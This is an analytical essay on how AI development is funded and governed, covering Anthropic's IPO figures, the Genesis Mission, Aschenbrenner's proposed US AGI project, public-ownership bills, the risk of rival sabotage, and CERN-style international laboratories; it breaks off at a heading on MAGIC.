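Suppose a developer spends C(t) dollars on compute this year. Customers pay it v dollars for every dollar of that spending, and it can put a share b of the revenue back into compute after its other bills. Investors and lenders contribute F(t). Next year it can spend

C(t+1) = b · v · C(t) + F(t)

Better models raise v, because customers use them more or will pay more for them. The added revenue buys chips, which bring more progress. A lag of about a year is realistic, since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

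A project that lives on appropriations has a simpler equation:

C(t+1) = A(t+1)

A is the sum that the legislature votes for that year. The right-hand side includes nothing about the models, so a much better model brings in no extra money unless it changes legislators' minds. In most years they adjust the previous sum slightly, but occasionally they cut it to nothing. If the chance of a cut to nothing is q each year, the project survives T years with probability (1 − q)^T. At q = 5%, it has a 90% chance of lasting two years and a 60% chance of lasting ten.

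In October 2026, Anthropic's prospectus for its first public sale of shares included enough figures to estimate the first equation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 on marketing and fees to companies that resell its model, Claude. So b is at most about 0.8, and lower after staff pay.

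The third-quarter figure is less clear. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports "an additional $5 billion in computing costs", probably in addition to the $5.6 billion that UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives for the second quarter. The table assumes this and sets b at 0.8.

| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per compute dollar (v) | Next year's compute spending from revenue alone, relative to this year's (b · v) |
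|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 | 0.4 times |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.82 | 1.5 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10.6 billion | about $1.60 | 1.3 times |

At the rates of early 2025, Anthropic's revenue would have paid for less than half as much compute a year later. Instead, its compute bill nearly quadrupled, because v more than tripled and investors covered the shortfall. Even in the first half of 2026, revenue alone could have raised spending by only about 50% a year. If chips also deliver 30% more compute per dollar each year, as Berg and Ho assumed, total compute would roughly double annually, whereas the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing fourfold or more a year.

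Investors therefore supply much of the money in what looks like a loop between customers and chips. They can also break the loop, because if v falls below 1/b ($1.25 here), spending shrinks unless they put in more, and they are least likely to do so when customers are leaving. The two sources of money are linked in other ways too. Anthropic sold $26 billion of its new shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, which supply it with chips or computing power (Anthropic, 2026). A fall in AI spending would hurt them at the same time as Anthropic.

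Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, but some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell 6.4% on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The IPO still went ahead at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options.

A government can initially appropriate far more than any one company spends, but its budget then has trouble keeping up with private spending. Suppose a public project begins with k times the compute spending of the largest outside developer, and the legislature keeps its budget constant. If the outside developer's spending grows by a factor of G each year, it catches up after ln(k)/ln(G) years. A project that starts four times as large stays ahead for two years if its competitor doubles its spending annually, and for one year if its competitor quadruples it. So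 appropriations would be a poor way to fund a slow takeoff, even without budget cuts like NASA's.

### What the Genesis Mission pays for

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a plan for the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, data and scientists in one system for running experiments with AI. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Federal officials have compared the programme to the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

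But Genesis applies AI to science rather than pooling the development of AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the 24 organisations that signed collaboration agreements with the U.S. Department of Energy, but they still compete with one another and keep their own chips, staff and research results. The executive order also calls for a "dramatic acceleration in AI development", as Fortune quoted it, and the department funds some model-building. One consortium, led by Argonne National Laboratory, has $30 million for models that specialise in science, according to Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications. Anthropic spent about that much each day on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026.

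In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and 4 by non-profits, with 342 institutions taking part in all. The largest award is $60 million over three years to speed up the building of nuclear power stations and make them cheaper to run. The department can still withdraw any award before it issues the money.

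Most awards are far smaller. The call offered $293 million, according to MeriTalk, or about $1 million for each of the 278 projects. Skinner (2026) says the projects share up to $5 billion, but seems to confuse this call with the whole programme. The larger number comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) and covers research awards, data and facilities committed by more than 15 agencies.

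The programme is also designed to drop most of its projects after the first phase. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the department received over 5,000 applications, that the first phase lasts nine months and that the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects about one project in ten to continue. Some scientists worry that teams will chase quick results to win the next round. In October the department chose 12 projects for the larger second phase, which share $159 million.

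Companies have promised more than the call was worth. In July, partners committed over $800 million in computing, model access, expertise and some cash. On 8 October, the White House announced another $2.4 billion from 11 companies. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and smaller sums from the other six.

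According to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, these pledges consist of computing credits and software, and the White House has not said how it valued them or when the companies will deliver them. Credits valued at list price cost a company less than their face value to provide. The pledged computing also uses scarce chips that paying customers want, and The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* notes that nobody has explained how the companies will reserve capacity for scientists.

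Congress has provided modest funding so far. According to Granted AI, it appropriated $150 million specifically for the AI models through September 2026, and another $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. The department's first awards, of over $320 million in December 2025, came from both that year's tax-cut law and its ordinary budget. The administration has continued to cut grants for other research, including studies of chronic disease and climate change, according to Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026).

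### How the sums compare

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to the Financial Times. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion by the end of October. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI told investors that month that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in September, so OpenAI's figure is uncertain.

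The table takes American GDP as about $32 trillion. The Apollo and NASA shares come from the earlier comparison with the Manhattan Project.

| | Sum | Share of one year's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending plans for 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |
| All of NASA at its peak, 1966 | | over 0.7% |
| Apollo at its peak | | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's proceeds from its November share sale | $117.6 billion | 0.4% |
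| Anthropic's revenue, annual rate in October | $81 billion | 0.25% |
| OpenAI's revenue, annual rate in October | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Genesis Mission, all federal commitments | over $5 billion | 0.02% |

The four companies plan to invest a share of GDP nearly six times Apollo's at its peak. This somewhat overstates their US spending on AI hardware, because they also build abroad and buy other things. Juniewicz's narrower figure of 0.8% is still twice Apollo's share. Anthropic's sale raised almost as much, relative to GDP, as Apollo cost in its most expensive year. The Genesis commitments would be about a twenty-fifth of Apollo's share even if the agencies spent them all in one year.

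A pooled project could match Apollo's scale without any public money, so long as it kept its customers.

### If a pooled project stopped selling its models

A government might want to stop selling to customers for security reasons, to keep the best models from foreign rivals, or to put every chip into research. Research would gain the chips that had been serving customers. At Anthropic, these accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, so research compute could grow by up to 37%. At OpenAI, products used about half of all compute in 2025, so research compute could double. If inputs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, these one-time gains equal about three months of growth at Anthropic and six months at OpenAI.

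At October's rates, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $131 billion a year. Ending marketing and resellers' fees might save a fifth of that, if OpenAI's costs resemble Anthropic's. The project would then need about $105 billion every year to go on as before, which is more than four times NASA's present budget and a little under half of the $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's larger scenario. The funding gap would also widen quickly, because Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone and no legislature increases funding that fast in peacetime.

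The project could not cut its costs much either. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade in an earlier draft of its prospectus, and about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable even if it didn't use the capacity. Later tallies that include conditional deals reach about $800 billion. A legislature that took over Anthropic would also take over those contracts, unless it passed a law to break them.

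In a short takeoff, though, cash could replace revenue. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's money on hand before the sale at $131 billion. With the $117.6 billion from the sale, it would have nearly $250 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute contracts will cost $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic could pay for these contracts for more than two years without any revenue, if it had no other costs. The money would outlast a takeoff of a few months, but not the three-year median in Davidson's model. A government would need control of the company to use this cash, and buying it outright would cost far more than the cash is worth.

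As a compromise, a project could hold back its newest model and keep selling older ones. Customers would switch to any competitor with a better model, so v would fall over months. A project that had absorbed every American developer would lose customers more slowly and could charge more, because it would face less price competition. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models in 2026 and told investors that more cuts were possible, which a monopoly would have little reason to do. Businesses would therefore help fund the faster takeoff by paying higher prices, even if taxpayers did not.

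Relying on revenue also makes it harder to stop for safety. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. Such a company can pause a training run, and Anthropic delayed one over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But a long pause would let competitors take the customers who pay the bills. thezvi reads the prospectus as ruling out a general slowdown unless the rest of the industry joins in.

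A publicly funded project could hold back a dangerous model for a year and still pay its bills, though its sponsors might then question the funding. I think pausing would still be easier for it than for a company that relies on revenue, because a legislature can decide to fund a pause and customers won't.

### Public projects that lost their votes

Large public science projects have a mixed record of keeping their funding. In 1987 President Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider, an underground particle accelerator 87 kilometres around, to be built south of Dallas at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had passed $11 billion, the Cold War was over and Congress was trying to cut the deficit. Congress cancelled the collider that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug some 23 kilometres of tunnel.

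The same Congress also nearly cancelled the International Space Station's predecessor. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep it, and voted against the collider the next day. The station that grew out of it went on to fly for decades. A cancellation rate calculated from surviving projects would not reflect how close some of them came to being cancelled.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has instead been delayed. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. They expected it to cost about €5 billion to build and to start running in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will start in 2034, and the reactor will begin using the fuel meant to produce large amounts of fusion energy in 2039. In 2008 the US Congress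 provided only $10.7 million of the $160 million the government had requested for ITER that year, and the other members could do nothing about it.

Yearly budget votes do not explain most of ITER's delay. Its members make many of the parts and ship them to France, where engineers found that some large pieces did not fit together as designed. A pooled AI project among several governments might have similar trouble if each insisted on training part of the system in its own country.

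Even a project that Congress supports can stop if Congress fails to pass funding. Less than two weeks before Trump signed the Genesis order, the US government reopened after a 43-day shutdown, during which it had furloughed about 1,400 staff of the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. A six-week interruption would hardly matter to a collider project, but it would take up about a quarter of a six-month takeoff.

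Legislators can reduce this risk by voting several years of money in advance. Congress did this for Groves during the war and for semiconductor factories in the 2022 CHIPS Act, which provided $39 billion in grants, but it did not do so for the collider. Giving up yearly votes also makes it harder for legislators to take money back from a project that has become dangerous.

### What revenue cannot buy

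The first equation assumes that a developer with money can spend it. In practice there is a ceiling, P, on how much capacity suppliers can deliver in a year:

C(t+1) = the smaller of b · v · C(t) + F(t) and P(t+1)

P depends on chip factories, power stations, grid connections and permits. Anthropic appears to be near this ceiling. It has a great deal of unspent cash, yet it told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. If the ceiling limits Anthropic, another $10 billion from a legislature would mostly raise the price of chips.

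Governments can raise the ceiling more directly. Anthropic's prospectus lists delays in getting power, caused by permits, lawsuits and supply problems, as a risk. The company has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, but this does not move them to the front of the queue for a connection. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Changing those rules could bring forward data centres that companies have already paid for, at almost no public cost, and would help every developer without requiring a merger.

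Priority orders under the Defense Production Act would make a pooled project faster than its competitors by diverting chips from them. They would not increase the country's chip supply, at least until factories expanded.

Purchase guarantees instead make investors and lenders willing to provide more money. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that half of the $103 billion a year of capacity in Anthropic's largest contracts goes unsold. A government that promised to buy the unsold half would pay about $13 billion a year on average, and lenders could treat the whole $103 billion as safe. That is much cheaper than buying the capacity outright. But if demand did collapse, the government would owe over $50 billion in a single year, probably in the middle of a recession. The government already offers billions in export financing for American-built AI infrastructure abroad, according to TNW's *White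 House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

A loan guarantee would help most if banks considered the developer risky. Anthropic has just raised over $100 billion from private investors, so at the end of 2026 the case for a guarantee is weak. It would be stronger if AI shares crashed and the revenue loop stalled, because a government could then keep construction going for a fraction of what the companies had been spending.

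Governments can also lower the ceiling. The Trump administration suspended Microsoft from a visa programme hours before Trump honoured the company's chief executive at the October science summit. The suspension was part of a wider effort to make technology firms hire fewer foreign workers.

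## Proposals for a single US project, from Aschenbrenner to the calls for public ownership

Congress has approved modest sums for the Genesis Mission, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it to approve trillions for AI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI would soon match human researchers and that the US government would then take charge of it. People in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for AI for years, but his essays brought the idea to a much wider audience.

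### What Aschenbrenner expects

Aschenbrenner's chapter on government, *The Project* (2024), is mainly a forecast. He expects each new generation of models to alarm more people until, around 2026 or 2027, officials start asking whether the US needs an AGI Manhattan Project. He compares this to Covid. In late February 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP.

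Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and the project to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He wants the project to use every chip it can find and to bring in allies, including Britain for DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips. His model for cooperation with allies is the wartime Quebec Agreement between Britain and the United States.

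Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the companies that own the data centres, and doesn't think the government has to nationalise anything. He also says the arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The choice matters a great deal for speed, because a joint venture could put all the researchers and chips under one management, whereas Boeing and Lockheed Martin compete for contracts and guard their designs from each other.

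Aschenbrenner wants the project mainly for reasons other than speed. He thinks private companies cannot stop China from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also wants the United States to have a large enough lead that it can slow down when necessary. A merged project could delay a training run by three months to check that a model was safe, while competing laboratories would all have to agree to wait.

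### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner expects about a hundred million AI systems to do AI research, making ten years of progress in one. He reasons in an earlier chapter that algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of about 100,000 in a decade, and that automated researchers could plausibly make progress ten times as fast.

The parallelisation exponent λ provides a check on Aschenbrenner's claim of a tenfold speedup. Replacing about 300 human researchers with a hundred million AI systems of equal ability would multiply research labour by roughly 330,000. A tenfold speedup from that increase implies a λ of about 0.18, less than half of Epoch's central value of 0.4, which would make research about 160 times as fast. His claim therefore already allows for a great deal of duplicated work and waiting.

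It may still be too optimistic, because the extra researchers would share a limited supply of chips. Aschenbrenner considered this the most important obstacle, but thought that AI researchers would get more out of each experiment and make fewer mistakes. But if research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models, most of the hundred million researchers would not have the chips to test their ideas.

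The tenfold speedup comes from automation, so a single company with enough chips could also achieve it. Aschenbrenner expects the cost of training to leave only two or three leading developers. Merging two or three equal developers would give a head start of six to ten months if their inputs were growing fourfold a year. Once AI systems did the research, the merger would shorten a one-year intelligence explosion to eight or nine months, assuming λ = 0.4.

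He also wants the government to step in a couple of years before the explosion, to leave time to improve security and build a working merged laboratory. The earlier calculations support his timing, since a pool of four developers would take about a year to get six months ahead. A merger during the explosion would add chips but distract the people in charge when their attention was most needed.

### Two proposals made in Washington

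Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. All 12 members approved the *2024 Report to Congress*, which put the program first among ten priorities. The full recommendation takes up only a paragraph and two bullet points in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*. Congress would give the executive branch money and the power to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority ratings for defence orders under the Defense Production Act.

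The Commission clearly wanted acceleration. It defined the programme's aim as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It used AGI to mean systems that surpass the best human minds at every task, which is closer to what other writers call superintelligence. But it gave no budget, date or estimate of how much time the programme would save, and Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that it offered no specific investment strategies.

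Despite its name, the programme would not merge the companies either. They would work under contract, much as vaccine makers did for Operation Warp Speed. Multi-year contracts would protect them from the annual budget votes that ended the Superconducting Super Collider. The DX rating would move the industry's orders ahead of other buyers', but it would give any one developer little advantage if all of them had it, because orders from Google and OpenAI would have the same priority.

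The Commission wants the US to hurry because of competition with China. The Commission's chapter on *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* predicts that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence for such a race "threadbare" in The Obsolete Newsletter.

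The other proposal puts security first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, laboratory staff and data-centre builders. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which studies the national security risks of AI. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that the United States has no lead until this changes. A merger that saved a year would give the United States little advantage over China if Chinese spies could copy the result.

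The Harrises also want speed. They point to about $250 billion in announced Chinese infrastructure investment, adjusted for local prices, as a possible first step towards a national superintelligence programme. That is about a third of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Laboratory staff told them in February 2025 that AI already wrote as much as half of their company's code and would write 75% by the end of the year. These numbers suggest that takeoff could begin soon, but they don't show that a national project would reach superintelligence faster.

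Some of the Harrises' security measures would slow the project down. They say that moving the supply chain for data-centre parts out of China would take years. They also report that a large fraction of researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals. If research depended only on staff, a pool of four developers would go about 1.7 times as fast as one developer at λ = 0.4. That would fall to about 1.5 times if a third of the pool's staff could not get security clearance. Some of the excluded researchers might also go to work for Chinese developers. Losing these researchers would slow the project less as AI systems took over the research, while stolen models would become more dangerous.

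One former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the company understood the threat but expected no serious punishment for poor security, and feared falling behind if it spent more on security. A merger would remove the fear of falling behind American competitors, but so would a law imposing the same security rules on every lab.

### Public ownership

In 2026 several proposals for government ownership had little to do with winning an AI race. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. The bill would make large AI companies issue enough new shares to give the public half of their stock. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

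A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge without paying for it. He wants the government to be able to block harmful decisions, and his Senate office quotes him as saying that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down".

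The bill would nevertheless prevent the commission from pooling the companies, because it could not use its votes to coordinate firms that compete in the same market. The same rule might stop it from making OpenAI and Anthropic pause together, which would let both slow down without losing customers.

The bill would probably slow AI development by making money scarcer. Whenever a company issued new shares, to investors or to its own staff, it would have to give the government an equal number, so existing owners would give up twice as much stock to raise money. The payments to the public could cost even more. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects 5% of that, or $350 billion a year, to pay every American more than $1,000. Payments could not require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own half the stock,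 the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for it to receive $350 billion. That is nearly as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were not making a profit and that the bill was unlikely to become law. But some Republicans like the general idea. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies.

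The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calling on the government to use the Defense Production Act to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in private hands and its control a question of sovereignty. However, the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, nearly 5% of a year's GDP. Ackerman wants public control of AI, but a government that owned every laboratory could also order them to merge, so a later administration could use his plan to speed up AI development.

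Adam Thierer opposes all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects both to "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and to "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, which he says senior officials had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that a society finds out which ideas work through competition, and that under nationalisation officials would choose the firms and the technical approaches instead. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

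Thierer's argument is strongest against a full merger, since a single national laboratory could discourage outsiders with new ideas even more than the star scientists in the life-science studies did. It is weaker against Sanders's bill, which would keep the companies separate and make fair competition one of the commission's goals. But the government would then regulate the big AI companies, buy from them and own half of each, so a start-up might reasonably doubt that it would be treated fairly.

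### How a rival might respond

Aschenbrenner, the Commission and the Harrises all want the United States to beat China. Their critics ask what China would do once it saw an American project trying to win outright. The best-known answer is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, later the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs. The paper predicts that rivals would sabotage such a project. It argues that China would have a reason to stop the project before it finished, because the United States could dominate China if it kept control of a superintelligence, and losing control could be a catastrophe for China too.

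China could begin by spying on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally attack power plants or data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this standoff, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack.

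A simple calculation shows how much sabotage would offset the gain from pooling. Suppose merging saves H months, a successful attack costs D months, and the merger raises the chance of such an attack by p. The merger then saves time on average only if

H > p · D

If merging saves a year and successful sabotage delays the project by two years, the merger is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of such sabotage by less than 50 percentage points. If merging saves only six months, the threshold falls to 25 points. Only the increase matters, because China could also attack the laboratories if they stayed separate.

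It isn't obvious whether p would be large. A national project would announce its aim and probably gather its chips at a few large sites, which are easy to find. But soldiers and intelligence agencies would guard it better than a company could guard itself. An attacker would also have to know when the project was close to success, and research progress is much harder to see than a data centre. During a takeoff lasting a few months, China might not find out in time. A physical attack on American soil would risk nuclear war, so covert sabotage seems more likely, and that would delay the project without ending it.

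Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more general objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational enough to recognise this. If both assumptions are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, China would also recognise the danger of losing and might go to war to prevent it. They add that racing would leave both countries less time to make their systems controllable, and that the winner's own democracy might not survive so much power.

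"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers restraint if the other also holds back, and races only for fear of being left behind. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 4q and racing 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one half. Inspections that made each side more confident that the other was holding back could therefore end the race without changing what either wanted.

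The obvious reply is that q is low. Aschenbrenner expects China to mount a formidable effort whatever the United States does, and thinks a country with a comfortable lead can be more cautious than one that is nearly level. He also proposes a deal like the ones that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on AI with military uses, in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that the United States would not use its systems against them.

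China would have to believe that promise from a country about to gain a decisive advantage over it. The Soviet Union faced a milder version of the problem in 1946 and refused. The Harrises would make the offer even harder to accept, because they want an American project to disrupt similar projects abroad from the start.

The objection is weaker if superintelligence would bring only a moderate advantage, because China would then have less reason to risk a war. But the United States would also have less reason to pool its laboratories in a hurry.

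### Whether the government has to take over

Aschenbrenner calls a single US project inevitable. Sceptics reply that the American government never gathered electricity, steel, computing or the internet into a single secret project, though all had enormous military value. The government bought what it needed, paid for research and left most of the work to companies and universities.

His defenders think AI has a bottleneck that those technologies lacked. Only a few huge plants could supply the material for a bomb, and training the most advanced models similarly requires an enormous number of chips. A government can find and control large data centres much more easily than it could have controlled electricity. This makes a takeover feasible, but the government could also use the bottleneck to regulate companies without merging them.

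The government may also act too late. If the first AI system alarming enough to provoke a government takeover can already do AI research, several companies and countries may be close to having similar systems. A single project would then have little to monopolise. It would have a better chance of a monopoly if AI became economically disruptive some years before it could do AI research.

The Covid comparison also counts against a merger, because the government got its vaccines through contracts with competing companies. Officials who wanted influence over AI could similarly offer laboratories help with security in return for a say in decisions. This would address some of Aschenbrenner's concerns about theft and control but would not speed up research.

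### Aschenbrenner's dates at the end of 2026

Enough time has passed to compare some of his forecasts with events.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings large technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | Met by the industry: OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual rate of about $131 billion in October |
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Largely met on written tests |
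| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Met early, by the Commission in November 2024 |
| A merged government project is under way | Late 2026–28 | Not met, but not yet overdue |
| AI agents start to automate software engineering widely | 2027–28 | Met early inside some AI companies: Anthropic says Claude writes over 80% of its code |
| Developers have trained models on a cluster costing over $100 billion | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
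| The intelligence explosion begins | 2028–29 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

He also expected companies worth $10 trillion by about now. Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half the stock implies that all the large AI companies together were worth about $14 trillion in June 2026, so probably none of them had reached $10 trillion.

Aschenbrenner's predictions have been more accurate on technology and revenue than on politics. In 2026 the White House took several measures on AI, but none merged the laboratories. He expected Congress to pay for chips and power, but private investors have done so instead. That weakens one reason for a government project, because the companies don't need government money, but it doesn't affect his argument about theft and control.

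The intelligence explosion is harder to judge in advance. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is well short of the tenfold increase by 2028 or 2029 that Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on.

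## CERN for AI and MAGIC: joint public laboratories with opposite effects on speed

Aschenbrenner's project would belong to the United States, with allies joining on American terms. Other writers want several governments to run a laboratory together, often modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Two of the more detailed proposals would have opposite effects on the pace of AI, because one would add a developer and the other would shut down every developer but one.

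### What governments share at CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, partly to stop physicists from leaving for the United States. By 2025 it had 25 member states, which together contribute a little over a billion Swiss francs a year in proportion to their national income. Each state has one vote on the Council, which approves the budget and appoints the director-general. A new member commits for at least seven years, which protects CERN from the sort of sudden vote that ended the Superconducting Super Collider.

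Steady funding has not made CERN quick. Its Council approved the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's biggest accelerator, in 1994, and the first protons circulated in it in 2008.

CERN's members share the accelerator, but international teams of universities and institutes build and largely pay for the detectors that record the collisions. Two of these teams, ATLAS and CMS, study the same questions separately so that each can check the other's results, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. In the takeoff models, this would correspond to pooling compute while keeping rival research groups. CERN's founding treaty also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, conditions that few governments would accept for a laboratory building AGI.

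### What people mean by a CERN for AI

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took up the idea in 2024, when she proposed a research council that would pool Europe's AI resources as CERN does for physics. But people use the label "CERN for AI" for very different plans. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the Simon Institute, a policy group, which counted 14 proposals and three existing projects. They include a public competitor to the commercial laboratories, an international institute for testing models, a scheme to secure computing power for Europe and a joint project to build the most advanced models.

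In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, lists what his definition leaves open, such as the project's goals, member countries and legal status. The open question that matters most for speed is whether governments start a new laboratory, which adds a competitor, or build one out of the existing companies, which removes several.

### A European laboratory

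*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a new laboratory that would aim to build general-purpose AI people can trust. Its founding members would be EU and neighbouring countries, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

The budget comes from an earlier estimate by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues in *CERN for AI* (2024). They expected the first three years to cost about €31.5 billion. Of this, €13 billion would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, €5 billion would connect them, and €6.5 billion would pay for buildings, cooling and power equipment. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 people an average of €500,000 a year, and €2.5 billion would cover energy and other running costs.

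The laboratory's programme directors would give grants to universities and companies across Europe for projects lasting five to seven years, much as the American defence research agency DARPA does. In-house teams at a central site would do sensitive work and train large models. At least a quarter of the money for staff and computing would go to basic research on making AI reliable. Representatives of the member countries would decide strategy, and managers would make daily decisions.

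Juijn and colleagues thought this much hardware would make the laboratory competitive with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two B200 chips, and a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the total is about a million H100-equivalents. That was as much as Meta Superintelligence Labs had in December 2025 and about 60% of what OpenAI had. But if OpenAI's compute has tripled since then, it now has about five million. The same money would buy more computing power today than in 2024, but not five times as much.

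Juijn and colleagues at the Centre wanted Europe to "topple the game board" by funding three to ten approaches that American companies neglect, such as systems whose limits engineers can prove mathematically. They did not expect to win by size, and they advised against competing at the companies' existing strengths. The 2025 blueprint says that only about one programme in ten might succeed, and that the laboratory should eventually be able to advance the most capable systems, but not necessarily at the start.

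### MAGIC

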